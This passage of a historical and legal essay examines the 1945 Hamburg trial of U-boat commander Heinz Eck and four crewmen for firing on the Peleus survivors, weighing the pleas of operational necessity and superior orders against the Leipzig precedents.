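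U-852 moved off but soon returned. Liossis and the men with him heard somebody hail them, and then a machine gun opened fire. They pressed themselves into the shallow hollow of the raft. A searchlight swept the water, the Germans threw grenades at the rafts, and the submarine rammed them several times. The rafts did not sink because they had a buoyant filling.

This went on until about one in the morning. Most accounts, including the Commission's summary of Eck's evidence, describe five hours of firing, but that figure probably includes the questioning and the time U-852 was away. In the passage of cross-examination that Bennett quotes from the court file, Eck agreed only that he had *stayed* at the place for five hours. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the submarine left nearly five hours after the torpedoing. The shooting may have come in bursts as the boat moved from one piece of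 wreckage to the next.

The third officer survived the attack but died later. The British seaman who nursed him repeated in a written statement what the dying man had told him. One defence counsel objected to this as second-hand evidence, but the court used its discretion to admit it. A Portuguese steamer eventually picked up Liossis, a Greek seaman and the British seaman. The prosecutor said they had been in the water for more than 25 days, but Bennett and the U.S. Naval Institute both date the rescue to 20 April, which makes it 38 days. The U.S. Naval Institute counts four men rescued, but the Commission's figure of three is safer because it matches the sworn statements before the court.

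### How the log led to Hamburg

U-852 continued south and on 1 April sank the British ship Dahomian off the Cape of Good Hope. This time Eck did not have the survivors killed. An unsigned service history in the IBCC Digital Archive describes the contrast as strange and states that in 1945 nobody knew U-852 had sunk the Dahomian. That is hard to believe, because by then the British had held the submarine's log for more than a year.

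Early in May 1944, aircraft of two Royal Air Force squadrons attacked U-852 off Somaliland. According to a press report in IBCC Digital Archive's *Capture of U852*, one aircraft's radio operator sighted the boat on the surface from some miles away. As it tried to dive, his pilot dropped depth charges on either side of it and forced it up again. Seven of the crew died. Eck ran the damaged boat aground near Ras Mabber, as PBS's *U-852* recounts, and the British captured the surviving crew.

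The Germans had failed to destroy U-852's log, and the British found an entry for 13 March recording that the submarine had torpedoed a ship roughly where the Peleus went down. The three rescued men could describe the attack, and the log linked it to U-852, whose crew were already prisoners. Five of those crewmen gave evidence for the prosecution. They had seen Hoffmann, Weisspfennig, Lenz and Schwender firing or throwing grenades towards the rafts. At the prosecution's request, the court arranged for the press not to publish the witnesses' names.

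The Hamburg court had far better evidence than the Leipzig judges had. The prosecution had witnesses from among both the survivors and the U-boat's crew, and all five accused chose to testify.

### Eck's account

Dr Todsen, who defended Eck with a naval officer named Meckel, opened by telling the court that his client had acted from "operational necessity" and not out of cruelty, as Evening Star's *Torpedoed Peleus* (1945) reported. Eck said his orders were to keep the boat concealed as far as possible in the South Atlantic, where so many others had been lost. After the sinking he ordered small arms on deck because he had heard of cases in which survivors' presence had led to the loss of a U-boat. He then decided to destroy the rafts and all the wreckage. He thought the rafts would show an aircraft exactly where the ship had sunk and, by that stage of the war, might carry modern signalling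 equipment.

He said that he saw nobody on the rafts when he opened fire, and thought the survivors had jumped off. When he realised that machine guns would not sink the rafts, he ordered the grenades. It was clear to him that the men could no longer be saved. His orders forbade him to take them on board, and before sailing he had heard how an aircraft attacked a U-boat carrying survivors of the Laconia. He concluded from that story that the enemy put military reasons before human ones, and thought this justified what he did.

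Eck and his crew were depressed afterwards. He told them over the loudspeaker that he had made the decision with a heavy heart, and that if they felt too much sympathy, they should also think of their wives and children dying in air raids at home. Halse asked him whether he had meant sympathy for the wreckage. Eck replied that it had been quite clear to him that the survivors would die too. According to the Commission, he realised that his shooting would kill them.

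After this answer the two sides differed little on the facts. Eck maintained that he had aimed at the rafts and accepted the deaths of the men. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Auftakt der Hamburger Prozesse* (2017) summarises his defence the same way. Halse argued that Eck had known there must be men on the rafts, and called it cold-blooded murder. Liossis's evidence fits Halse's version better, because hailing a raft implies a belief that someone is on it. But it was dark and the men lay as flat as they could, so Eck may have seen no one when the firing began. Bennett thinks it uncertain whether the men or the rafts were the main target, and adds that in practice they were the same target.

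Halse also asked Eck why he had not left. Eck said the submarine could do about 5 knots on the surface. Bennett calls this a lie and gives the maximum for the type as 19.2 knots. Eck disputed that he had spent five hours in darkness, saying the moon had come up. He said he had seen no immediate danger that night and had stayed "because I wanted to destroy the rafts". He did not agree that leaving at once would have been much safer.

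Eck consistently refused to blame his superiors. In a statement made as a prisoner in 1944, he said that he had never received orders, before sailing or on the voyage, to shoot survivors or eliminate them in any other way. His counsel objected that nobody had warned him that the statement could be used against him, and Halse withdrew it for the time being, but Eck made the same point in court. He had on board the September 1942 order against rescuing survivors, but denied that it had anything to do with the shooting. The page with Legal Tools' *Trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell* also has a note on the case of Moehle, the flotilla commander who passed that order on. The note records no evidence that Moehle had briefed Eck.

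The British Admiralty wanted Eck to incriminate Dönitz because it was hoping for evidence to use at the Nuremberg trial. It admitted in an internal letter of November 1945 that it had spent "a good deal of time and thought" on persuading him to do so. Bennett believes that Eck kept his answers short and unhelpful to protect Dönitz. This plausibly explains his manner in court, but he was probably telling the truth when he denied acting on orders. He had already denied it at his first interrogation in June 1944, long before the Nuremberg trial, and he continued to deny it when blaming his superiors might have helped him.

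### Schnee's evidence

Todsen and Meckel needed an expert to confirm how dangerous Eck's position had been, and Schnee seemed ideal. He had sunk about 30 Allied ships and held one of Germany's highest decorations. He supported Eck on an important detail when counsel asked whether Eck should have used the night to get away. Schnee said that even in the best conditions the boat could have covered only about 150 sea miles, which would have made no difference to air reconnaissance.

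Halse then asked Schnee what he would have done in Eck's place. Schnee said that he did not know the case well enough to answer. Stevenson, the judge advocate, pointed out that Schnee had just been giving detailed evidence about it. Schnee then said that, now that the war was over, he could not put himself in such a difficult position. Stevenson replied that the end of the war had not deprived Schnee of his imagination. Schnee then said that he would have done his best to save lives, as all U-boat commanders did, and that he could explain the affair only by supposing that Eck had lost his nerve after the terrible experiences of the voyage. Asked whether he would have acted as Eck did if he had kept his nerve, Schnee answered, "I would not have done it."

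This badly damaged Eck's defence, because he had presented the shooting as a considered military decision and his own expert was excusing it as a breakdown. Schnee had a reason to distance himself from Eck. He had been on the staff of U-boat Command in March 1944 and would have been in trouble too if the killing had reflected its policy. But the Admiralty's inquiries supported him. After going through its files on suspicious sinkings, it told the War Office on 7 November 1945 that it knew of no other case in which a U-boat commander had deliberately tried to kill survivors.

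Stevenson later told the officers that Schnee had said he would have left the scene as fast and as far as possible. The Commission's account of Schnee's evidence contains no such answer. The closest passage is his remark about the 150 miles, which he made to explain why leaving would have achieved little.

### The four men who fired

Eck testified that he had ordered Hoffmann, Weisspfennig and Schwender to shoot, but had not ordered Lenz to. All four had fired or thrown grenades, and their accounts of what they thought they were doing differ considerably.

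The case against August Hoffmann, a junior officer, was the simplest. He admitted throwing grenades, and one survivor stated in writing that a grenade had hit one of the men who died on the rafts. His main defence was that he had followed Eck's order. His counsel, Dr Pabst, also argued that the prosecution had not proved the offence, and that the court would have to decide whether Hoffmann had meant to kill, had accepted that he might, or had only been careless.

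The ship's doctor, Walter Weisspfennig, told the court that German naval regulations forbade medical officers to use weapons offensively, and that he had disregarded the rule and used a machine gun because his commander ordered him to. He knew that the Geneva Convention protected him as a doctor partly because he was a non-combatant, but he did not know whether his regulations allowed him to refuse an order that broke it. He realised that there were survivors, but did not regard his use of the gun as offensive. It seems to have been offensive, since nobody was attacking the submarine and he had no patients to defend. Halse said that Weisspfennig's profession made his case worse and, in a remark that the Commission printed without comment, that a doctor had no right to bear arms except against "savages".

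Hans Lenz is the hardest of the five to understand. He was an engineer, but held the same rank as Eck. When he heard that Eck meant to remove all traces of the sinking, he went to Eck and said he disagreed with the order. Eck confirmed this in his evidence, and said he had told Lenz that he still thought the order was right. Lenz went below to write up what the survivors had told him, and at first took no part in the shooting.

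Later Lenz came up to the bridge and saw Schwender about to fire a machine gun. He took the gun and fired it himself in the direction of the target. He explained that he had long known Schwender as one of the worst sailors on the boat and thought him unworthy to carry out the order. In court he added that he had not wanted a human being to be hit by bullets from a soldier he considered bad. In his statement to the British, which a newspaper printed at the time, he said that he had disagreed with the order but "realised that it had to be carried out", and had fired two bursts.

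The explanation about Schwender badly damaged Lenz's defence, because his concern over who should shoot a human being showed that he knew he was not firing at wreckage. Halse told the court that Lenz had fired at a human form on a piece of debris, and that he could not understand how Lenz could plead superior orders when Eck had not ordered him to shoot. Lenz's objection also showed that an officer at the scene, with the same information as Eck about the danger from aircraft, had thought the order wrong before anyone carried it out. The teaching notes in ICRC's *The Peleus Trial* list several things he might have done instead, from refusing to take part himself to stopping his subordinates or arresting Eck.

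Wolfgang Schwender was the only one of the five who was not an officer. A newspaper gave his age as 19. He said he had fired under orders, at the wreckage and not at people. Pabst argued that Schwender had killed nobody, whether on purpose, through carelessness or by chance, and that punishing him would mean punishing thousands of soldiers who had shot at lifeless targets on orders. Halse replied that Schwender must have known there were people there. No evidence in the Commission's report shows that he hit anyone, and Lenz had stopped him at least once. But he was charged with being "concerned in the killing", which did not require the prosecution to match each death to a gun.

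Pabst represented Hoffmann and Weisspfennig as well as Schwender. The best argument for Schwender was that he was less guilty than the others, and Pabst had to make it against the interests of his other two clients. A British officer, Major Lermon, represented only Lenz.

### The arguments about the law

Professor Wegner, a German specialist in criminal and international law, spoke for all five. He tried to weaken the prosecution's reliance on the Llandovery Castle judgment by arguing that too much had happened since 1921 and that the psychology of a whole nation had changed. Germans, he said, had come to regard the Leipzig decision as treason and had treated those who defended it as traitors. The Commission's summary of his speech does not mention that the Reichsgericht had acquitted the two officers in 1928. If Wegner knew of the acquittal, it is surprising that he did not use it. Stevenson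 told the officers trying the case that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever challenged the principle stated in the judgment.

The defence also said it would prove that the custom of war had changed and that both sides now treated attacks on lifeboats and survivors as permissible in an emergency. Stevenson advised the court to hear this evidence. The argument could have seriously challenged a customary rule, but the defence's evidence did not support it.

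Wegner's third argument was that nobody may be punished except under a law that existed when he acted, which for these men meant the German criminal code of 1871. Halse and Stevenson both answered that this principle applied only to a state's domestic law. The Commission was less comfortable with such a broad answer and pointed out in a footnote that the court did not need to set the principle aside, because the killings had been crimes under both international and German law when the men committed them.

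One defence counsel wanted the court to decide whether the offence was murder, manslaughter or involuntary killing, a question that had mattered a great deal in Leipzig. Halse said the Hamburg court did not need to rule on it, because the charge was a violation of the laws and usages of war. A single offence therefore covered all five men, and the court could impose anything from a fine to death.

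### The verdicts and the sentences

Schwender tried to kill himself the night before the last day of the trial, but his guards stopped him, according to Evening Star's *Suicide Attempt* (1945). German women filled the public galleries that last day and seemed to the reporter to be treating Eck as a hero. Stevenson reminded the officers that the prosecution had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and that they must not dismiss a man's evidence merely because he was accused.

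The court found all five guilty on 20 October and, after hearing pleas in mitigation, sentenced Eck, Hoffmann and Weisspfennig to death by shooting. It sentenced Lenz to life imprisonment and Schwender to 15 years. A correspondent in the courtroom wrote that Eck "did not move a muscle". The five men petitioned against the result, but Field Marshal Montgomery, who commanded the British Army of the Rhine, confirmed the sentences on 12 November. A submarine officer named Heisig swore a statement linking the shooting of the survivors to the 1942 order, apparently in the hope of saving the condemned men. On 30 November a firing squad in Hamburg shot Eck, Hoffmann and Weisspfennig.

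The Commission could only suggest what had "probably" led the court to punish the men so differently. Lenz had to some extent opposed the order, which counted in his favour, but he had also joined in the shooting without being personally told to. The Commission thought the court had treated Eck's order as an extenuating circumstance for Schwender.

The suggestion about Schwender is incomplete, because Hoffmann and Weisspfennig had received the same order and the court had them shot. Schwender's age and low rank must also have helped him, and perhaps so did the doubt about what he had hit. Lenz's objection must have counted heavily, since he, unlike the men who died, could not say he had obeyed an order addressed to him. The Neuengamme exhibition, published by Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, adds that Lenz had made a full statement early in his captivity, and suggests that this and his initial refusal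 saved his life. He and Schwender both left prison before completing their sentences.

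## What the courts decided about necessity

The Hamburg court sentenced Eck to death without explaining why it had rejected his plea of operational necessity. The officers on the court may have believed that no danger ever justifies killing shipwrecked people. They may have believed that extreme danger could justify it, but that Eck had not faced such danger or that the killing had done nothing to reduce it. Or they may have disbelieved him, and thought he cited the threat from aircraft to excuse a killing he had ordered for some other reason.

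These views all end in a conviction, but they would have different consequences for a later commander. Under an absolute ban, his own danger would be irrelevant. If Eck lost only on his facts, a commander with a slower boat and less time might hope to win with the same defence. If the officers thought Eck was lying, later courts can learn very little about the law from their verdict. Honesty is also separate from necessity, because a commander can sincerely misjudge what he needs to do, or act from a bad motive while in real danger.

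### Leipzig: a sinking to hide

Nobody at the Leipzig trial seems to have argued that the lifeboats endangered U-86. The judges dealt with no such plea, and Dithmar and Boldt could hardly have raised one while they refused to describe the firing. The evidence also weighed against such a claim. According to the Morning Post report in Papers Past, Patzig spent an hour looking for proof against the hospital ship before he decided to remove all trace of his crime. U-86 was still on the surface when the firing ended, although a commander who feared an attack would have had good reason to dive.

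Saalwächter, the naval expert, came closest to a defence based on danger. He reminded the judges of the British panic parties and said that U-boat commanders had to be suspicious even of lifeboats. Such suspicion might excuse a commander who fired at a boat approaching him in the dark, but Patzig had already taken men out of two of these boats and questioned them.

One defence counsel argued that it had been necessary to kill the people in the boats so that they could not get home and rejoin the war. This argument is about winning the war rather than saving the submarine. It would equally justify killing any wounded soldier who might recover or any prisoner who might escape, so a court that accepted it would have to abandon the concept of hors de combat.

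Two naval witnesses for the defence described a similar outlook among U-boat officers. A Dr Trofer said that submarine commanders fully believed they were justified in destroying any enemies if it would injure the enemy nations. Vice-Admiral von Trotha said that as the U-boat war grew harsher, commanders became convinced that no feelings of humanity must check their efforts. Neither man had heard the evidence. When told of the charges, Trotha did not apply this explanation to the attack on the lifeboats and said only that he could not imagine how such incidents had occurred.

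The judges concluded that Patzig fired to keep the torpedoing secret. They mentioned the dangers of submarine service only when they asked whether he had killed with deliberation. They treated the strain of the work as a reason to call the crime manslaughter, not as a possible reason to find the killing lawful.

The rule the judges stated about people in lifeboats has no exception for necessity, and they endorsed Saalwächter's remark that "one is not legally authorized to kill defenseless people". The wording comes from the translation quoted by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the American court that tried the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS killing squads. The rule can be read as an absolute ban, but the judges did not decide whether necessity could be an exception, because nobody had asked them for one. Patzig, the only man who could have pleaded necessity for the order, was not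 in court. Neuner classes even the judges' findings about Patzig's own conduct as obiter dictum, meaning remarks that do not form part of the decision. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal called the judgment a "very telling precedent", but in a passage about obedience.

Counsel pleaded a different sort of necessity for the two officers themselves. They argued that Dithmar and Boldt had to expect Patzig to enforce his order with a weapon, which would have brought them under section 52 of the German Penal Code, on acts committed under duress. The judges rejected this. They reasoned that Patzig would have had to give up if his officers had refused, because he wanted secrecy and could not have had it with his own officers against him. In the judges' view, Dithmar and Boldt knew this perfectly well.

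The finding about Patzig's motive therefore also defeated the claim of coercion. This reasoning may be a little too simple, since a man willing to kill two boatloads of people to keep a secret might also have threatened two lieutenants. But nobody gave evidence of a threat, and shooting his own officers would have been much harder to hide from the crew just below deck.

### Stevenson's questions

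In Hamburg, Eck's defence centred on the plea of necessity, which the prosecutor, Halse, hardly answered. His closing speech, as the United Nations War Crimes Commission summarised it, deals with obedience, the Leipzig judgment and what Eck knew about the men on the rafts, but not with necessity. The judge advocate, Stevenson, answered the plea when he summed up.

He began by restating the ban on killing unarmed enemies. He then said that whether a belligerent may kill an unarmed person to save his own life had been much discussed, and that circumstances might arise in which such a killing could be justified, though "it is not necessary to imagine them".

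Stevenson's reservation is much narrower than the plea of operational necessity it addressed. The defence used that term to cover whatever the submarine needed to do to stay hidden, whereas Stevenson left open only killing to save one's own life. On a submarine, that comes close to killing to save the boat, because the crew are likely to die with it, but it does not extend to killing to complete a patrol. Eck had also told the court that he saw no immediate danger that night, so he probably fell outside even this reservation.

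Stevenson then told the officers to consider the case on Eck's own evidence, beginning with the five hours he had stayed near the scene. Eck had not used his speed to get away, and had preferred to go round shooting, "as he says", at wreckage. The delay is the most damaging fact in the case, because it conflicts with the fear he described. He believed that aircraft were hunting boats like his in these waters, yet he kept U-852 on the surface where he least wanted to be found, and his crew swept the sea with a searchlight for part of that time.

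Stevenson next asked whether machine-gun fire at rafts and large pieces of wreckage was an effective way to destroy every trace of a sinking. Eck had already largely answered this when he explained that he ordered grenades because gunfire had not sunk the rafts. The grenades did not sink them either. Machine-gun fire does little to sink a buoyant raft, but it can easily kill a man lying on it. Stevenson did not say this so directly, but his question invited the officers to compare the weapon with the purpose Eck claimed for it.

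He also asked whether it was not obvious that, whatever Eck did, a patch of oil would remain and show any aircraft that a ship had recently sunk there. If so, Eck could not have achieved his aim even by destroying every raft. This is a strong answer to Eck's worry that the rafts would mark the spot, but not to his other worry, that they might carry signalling equipment. Stevenson seems not to have addressed that one. A better answer to it is that Eck had one of the sunken ship's officers on board and could have asked him about signalling equipment. The questions Lenz asked him, as far as the accounts of the trial list them, were about the ship, its voyage, convoys and air escorts.

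Finally, Stevenson asked whether a commander "really and primarily concerned with saving his crew and his boat" would not have left as fast as possible, a course he attributed to Schnee. The point is sensible, though Schnee's printed evidence does not support it.

The questions about guns and oil concern whether the killing served its purpose, and the one about speed concerns whether Eck had a better option. Both issues bear on necessity, but the words "really and primarily concerned" are about his sincerity. An officer who answered Stevenson's last question against Eck might have meant that Eck had chosen badly, or that he had never been thinking mainly of his boat. Schnee's explanation, that Eck had lost his nerve, fits only the first meaning, because a man who panics may be entirely sincere and still kill people needlessly.

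### What the five hours cost

Schnee said that U-852 could have covered about 150 sea miles during the night at best. If the night lasted 12 hours and the boat kept a steady speed, it would have travelled at 12.5 knots. An aircraft that found the wreckage at dawn would then have had to search within 150 miles if Eck had left at once, but within only 87.5 miles if he left after five hours. Nobody presented this calculation to the court, and it only illustrates what Eck lost by staying.

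The area to be searched falls faster than the distance, because it depends on the square of the radius:

(87.5 ÷ 150)² ≈ 0.34

A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,700 square sea miles, and one with a radius of 87.5 miles covers about 24,100. By staying, Eck reduced the area an aircraft would have had to search for him by about two-thirds.

The result depends on the assumptions, and a shorter night makes it worse for him. At Bennett's top speed of 19.2 knots, Schnee's 150 miles would take less than eight hours. Losing five of those hours would leave about 54 miles and shrink the area to roughly an eighth of its size.

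Schnee thought such distances did not matter to air reconnaissance, and he had a point. A patrol aircraft flying at, say, 150 knots reaches the edge of the larger circle in an hour. Against air cover as thorough as he described, a commander might well think that tripling the search area would help him little.

But Schnee's point does not make staying any safer than leaving. If 150 miles from the wreckage was too close, 87.5 miles was worse. Eck's plan made sense only if he could remove everything, so that aircraft would have no starting point for a search. If he removed only part of it, the rest would still mark the spot, and his boat would be nearer to it than if he had left. He must have begun to see this when the machine guns failed, but he went on for hours.

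### What could be said for Eck

His case was nevertheless stronger than Stevenson's questions suggested. The recent losses of boats like his gave him good reason to think that aircraft would destroy any they found in that zone. His orders were to stay concealed, and U-boat Command's own expert thought that running would not take him out of reach. Someone who accepts all this can see how he might have concluded, without cruelty or dishonesty, that destroying the wreckage was the only thing left to try and that the lives of his whole crew were at stake.

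Wegner also cited a better precedent for necessity than he seems to have realised, the Caroline affair of 1837. He used it to argue that a man who acts for his government is not personally answerable, but the Commission objected that the affair was really about self-preservation. Rebels in Canada had chartered the Caroline to bring them supplies from the American side of the Niagara river. A British force crossed the river, seized the vessel, set it on fire and sent it down the falls, and two Americans died in the attack. Britain said that there had been no time to ask the American government to intervene. The United States admitted that a real necessity would have justified the raid, but denied that there had been one. Stevenson likewise disputed the facts of Eck's plea rather than the principle of necessity.

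The Caroline precedent would probably not have saved Eck. Britain argued that it had no time to do anything else, whereas Eck had most of a night. The Caroline was also supplying an armed rebellion when the British attacked it, while the men on the rafts were doing nothing to harm U-852.

Eck's reasons for destroying the rafts also did not by themselves justify killing the men. The ICRC's teaching questions on the trial ask separately about his leaving the survivors in the water, destroying their rafts and giving orders to fire on them. A danger that excuses the first may not excuse the others. Eck's orders and the threat from the air explain fairly well why he did not take about 15 or more men on board. To justify the shooting, he had to treat the rafts as the target and the men's deaths as a side effect, an argument that came back in 2025 after an American strike on a boat. Nothing in his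 evidence suggests that he looked for a way to deal with the rafts that would have given the men a chance to survive.

Eck told the court instead that it was clear to him the survivors could no longer be saved. He was wrong, since three of them lived through the attack and 38 days adrift, and others might have lived if he had left their rafts intact. In all those weeks no aircraft seems to have found the rafts, let alone traced U-852 from them. Eck could not have known this on 13 March, and nobody should judge his fear by it, but it suggests that a few rafts in mid-ocean were less dangerous to him than he and Schnee claimed.

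### Whether the law leaves room for the plea

All of this assumes that a grave enough danger could have made the killing lawful. The usual reply is that when states forbid something outright in war, they have already taken military necessity into account. They know that armies will want to break the rules under pressure, and they write in an exception where they are willing to allow for that. A commander therefore cannot use military necessity to justify breaking a rule that has no such exception.

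Article 23 of the Hague regulations on land warfare, from which the Leipzig judges took their rule, supports this reply. One of its clauses forbids the destruction of enemy property unless it is "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war". The clause on killing an enemy who has laid down his arms or can no longer defend himself, and has surrendered, contains no such words. The drafters are unlikely to have left out an exception for necessity by oversight, since they included one in the clause on property.

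Wegner came close to this distinction without noticing that it hurt his client. He quoted the American professor Charles Fenwick, who had written about the devastation German troops left during their partial retreat in 1917. Fenwick thought it difficult to say whether that destruction broke the law, because the prohibitions were conditional. That was a fair comment on rules about property. But Wegner used it to suggest that the rules of war in general were too uncertain to convict anyone, even though the rule against killing unarmed people was unconditional.

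The reply is not conclusive, however. The Hague regulations covered war on land, and at sea the ban rested on custom. Nobody drafts a custom, and it can have unwritten exceptions. It would also be odd to require a man to let himself be killed because people at a conference had considered his situation. Stevenson, who had every reason to make the prosecution's task easier, evidently considered the question open.

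The defence may have thought that the old custom was absolute, because counsel would not have needed to offer proof that the usage had changed to allow an exception for emergencies if the law had always contained one. The Commission, describing this argument, wrote that under the older usage lifeboats should not be attacked "under any conditions". But the defence failed to prove a new exception, which left the old rule unchanged, and the court did not have to say whether that rule was absolute.

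### Broad and narrow readings of the verdict

In its notes on the case, the Commission wrote that the case contains "no decision" on whether, or how far, operational necessity can legalise acts such as shooting at helpless survivors. It reasoned that the shooting had not been operationally necessary on the facts, since Eck could have saved his boat and crew more effectively without it. This narrow reading is about as close to the trial as any commentary could be, because Egon Schwelb, the Commission's legal officer, and two colleagues prepared the reports largely from shorthand and other notes of the hearings. The members of the Commission's legal committee also discussed the reports before publication.

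The seven officers never said that the shooting was unnecessary, so even this reading claims slightly more than anyone can know. The Commission took that finding from Stevenson's questions and assumed that the officers had answered them as he plainly expected. It also wrote that he "ruled" that the question of killing to save one's own life did not arise. But in the summing-up the Commission printed, he said only that such a killing might sometimes be justified and that the court had to look at the facts in front of it. The Commission's version is a reasonable account of where his argument led, but Stevenson, as judge advocate, did not decide the case, and the officers were free to reject the plea on a ground he had not offered them.

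On a broader reading, the trial is authority that necessity is no defence to killing survivors. This reading could come from the headnote, the short summary printed above the Commission's report, which records that the pleas of operational necessity and superior orders "were held not to free the accused from responsibility". Eck's plea of necessity did fail, whichever way the officers reasoned. But a lawyer who read only the headnote could easily mistake that outcome for a rule, particularly because the same sentence covers superior orders, on which Stevenson did give the court a firm statement of law.

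Another law report, *In re Eck and Others (The Peleus)* (1951), indexes the case under the binding force of the laws of war and the plea of necessity. The court never ruled on whether necessity can override the law, so the entry reflects only what the parties argued about.

The narrow reading is better because the broad one attributes to the officers a legal opinion that none of them expressed and that their legal adviser had deliberately avoided. The wording of the Hague regulations supports an absolute ban better than the Hamburg verdict does. The ICRC also treats the matter as open in its teaching questions. It asks students whether Stevenson ruled out military necessity as a justification, and then has them consider two harder cases under the later Geneva Conventions: firing on the shipwrecked as the only way to keep a submarine undetected, and firing on them to save the shooter's own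 life.

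## Why obeying the order was no excuse

Once the Hamburg court had rejected Eck's plea of necessity, his order had no legal basis, but that alone did not make the men who obeyed it guilty. Navies expect sailors to carry out orders without checking whether they are legal. Section 47 of the German code and the amended British manual both protected subordinates in most cases where an order turned out to be illegal. To decide whether the subordinates were guilty, the judges in Leipzig looked at what Dithmar and Boldt had actually known. In Hamburg, Stevenson told the court to consider what must have been plain to anybody.

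### What Dithmar and Boldt knew

The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Max Wielen and 17 Others* (1949), a report on a later case in which both sides relied on the Leipzig judgment, sets out the judges' reasoning at length. The judges said that a state at war wants its soldiers to kill the enemy and does not punish them for it, but only within the limits set by the law of nations. Outside those limits, a killing is a crime like any other. They added that the accused must know that what he is doing breaks international law. They accepted that this is often doubtful, because many of the rules are ambiguous and people in war must make important decisions with very little information.

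Neither the law nor the facts were in doubt in the attack on the lifeboats. The judges said that the rule against firing on them is "simple and is universally known". The officers of U-86 had stopped boats and questioned the people in them, so the facts were clear too. The judges then turned to obedience. They said that a subordinate has no duty to question an order and may count on its being legal, unless everybody, himself included, knows that the act is against the law.

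The words "himself included" are essential because Section 47 required that Dithmar himself knew the order was unlawful, not just that other people would have known. The judges treated how well known the rule was as evidence of this, reasoning that if everyone knows it is forbidden to kill people in lifeboats, then two professional naval officers know it. A defendant could in principle rebut this by showing how he had come to believe something else, but this was difficult for Dithmar and Boldt because they had refused to talk about the firing at all.

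The Commission later reduced the judgment to the general proposition that German law does not protect a man who obeys an order to break a "simple and universally known" rule. This leaves out whether the man knew the order was criminal, and it makes a legal test of what the judges had used as evidence of that knowledge. Defence counsel in the 1947 trial had read the judgment more accurately. They pointed out that the Reichsgericht had found "as a fact" that the two officers were fully aware of the crime, and argued that their own clients had had doubts at most.

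### What any sailor must have seen

Stevenson could have told the Hamburg court to follow the same method, since counsel had read section 47 aloud and argued from it, but he relied instead on the principle in the amended manual. He said it was "quite obvious" that no sailor or soldier can carry a library of international law, or have a professor at hand to tell him whether a command is lawful. If the case had needed careful study of the law, the officers on the court might well think it unfair to hold the subordinates responsible. But he asked them whether it was not obvious "to the most rudimentary intelligence" that an order to kill these helpless survivors was unlawful.

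The United Nations War Crimes Commission treated this passage as Stevenson's answer to a defence based on *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most crimes require. Wegner had argued that the rules of war were so vague that governments quarrelled over them, and that an individual could not be expected to know the law if states did not. He also argued that National Socialism had taught Germans to put the nation's will above any universal law, and that a man brought up on such teaching deserved some excuse for confusing right and wrong.

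Stevenson answered the first argument by distinguishing this rule from the vague ones. His test leaves no room for the second, because a court that asks what a very simple person would have seen does not need to know how badly propaganda had damaged the accused's judgement. In the printed summing-up, he never asks the officers trying the case to decide what Hoffmann, Weisspfennig or Schwender had really believed about the law.

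But Stevenson considered the order obviously unlawful only if obeying Eck really meant "the killing of these helpless survivors". Eck had told his men to destroy rafts and wreckage, and a simple person told to machine-gun an empty raft would see nothing illegal in it. Under this test, a man's beliefs about the law did not matter, but the court still had to decide from the evidence whether he knew there were people in the line of fire. Stevenson could have separated these two points more clearly, and the distinction mattered a good deal to Schwender.

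### Where the verdicts would differ

A young sailor might honestly believe, after years of propaganda, that he has a duty to kill enemy crews wherever he finds them. A court that believed him would have to acquit him under section 47, but under Stevenson's test it would convict him and might consider his upbringing in sentencing. The two tests differ less in practice, because judges who think everyone knows a rule will rarely believe a man who denies knowing it.

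The tests also give different results when an order is not obviously illegal but the defendant knows that it is. A junior officer who studied law before the war might recognise that an order breaks a rule few sailors have heard of, yet obey without objecting. The Leipzig judges could have convicted him because he knew. If obviousness were the only test, he would be acquitted, as would shipmates who didn't know the rule. Stevenson had no such defendant before him and would probably have disliked this result, but it follows from his reasoning.

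There was also some doubt about whether a subordinate had to know that his superior was knowingly breaking the law. In June 1921 the British Attorney-General, Sir Gordon Hewart, told the House of Commons that the German rule excused a subordinate unless he knew both that the act was unlawful and that his superior knew this too (Hansard, 1921). Eck had told Lenz that he thought it right to destroy all traces. On Hewart's reading, a man who knew that the shooting was illegal but believed that Eck was honestly mistaken would therefore have had a defence. The Leipzig judges did not have to deal with this problem, because Patzig had behaved throughout like a man who knew he was committing a crime. Under Stevenson's test, the superior's sincerity makes no difference.

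Weisspfennig's uncertainty about whether he could refuse an order that broke the Geneva Convention would not have helped him in either court, because neither test excuses a man for doubting his right to disobey. In his support, counsel quoted the 1944 edition of a treatise by Wheaton. According to the passage, officers and men can hardly tell when they are committing a war crime, and in any case act under "immediate dread of punishment" if they refuse. The fear was real, but it is a reason to obey an order one knows to be illegal, so it is relevant to duress or to the sentence.

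### Karl Neumann and the Dover Castle

The Reichsgericht had already applied the knowledge test in a defendant's favour. On 4 June 1921, six weeks before it convicted Dithmar and Boldt, it acquitted Karl Neumann over the sinking of another British hospital ship, the Dover Castle. He too had pleaded that he obeyed orders.

The London correspondent of the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, gave a full account of the trial. Early in the afternoon of 26 May 1917, in the Mediterranean, Neumann sighted several large steamers with two destroyers. He could see that the steamers were hospital ships, but they were zigzagging outside the area Germany had set for such ships, and he thought it his duty to torpedo them. He followed them until about six in the evening and hit the nearest, the Dover Castle. A destroyer tried to ram him and he dived. When he surfaced, the destroyers had taken off the crew and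 were heading for the African coast. The Dover Castle was still afloat, so he sank it with a second torpedo. He learned its name from the abandoned boats.

Neuner records the charge as the murder of six men. A Manchester Guardian correspondent reported in Papers Past's *U-Boat Commander* that Neumann admitted the facts and the hearing was over in a few hours. His defence was a German Admiralty order telling submarine commanders not to spare hospital ships they had grounds to suspect of carrying troops or munitions, except for certain ships it named. In 1917 the German government had also publicly accused hospital ships of carrying troops or munitions, and had announced that it would no longer respect hospital ships outside the routes it laid down.

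The prosecutor himself asked for Neumann's acquittal. He argued that Neumann could be punished only if he knew that his superiors had acted from criminal motives, and that the order had been legal. In his view, the Hague Convention protected hospital ships only when they carried men wounded at sea, and the British were using them for soldiers wounded on land. Papers Past's *Internal Germany* reports that defence counsel said he merely had to follow in the prosecutor's footsteps.

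The judges acquitted Neumann on a narrower ground. A semi-official statement from Berlin, in the same report, said that he was acquitted solely because he had obeyed his superiors, and that other proceedings would deal with the legality of their orders. Sir Ernest Pollock also told the Commons that the acquittal did not rest even partly on the argument about soldiers wounded on land (Hansard, 1921). But Neuner notes that no member of the Admiralty, whose admirals gave the order, ever stood trial at Leipzig.

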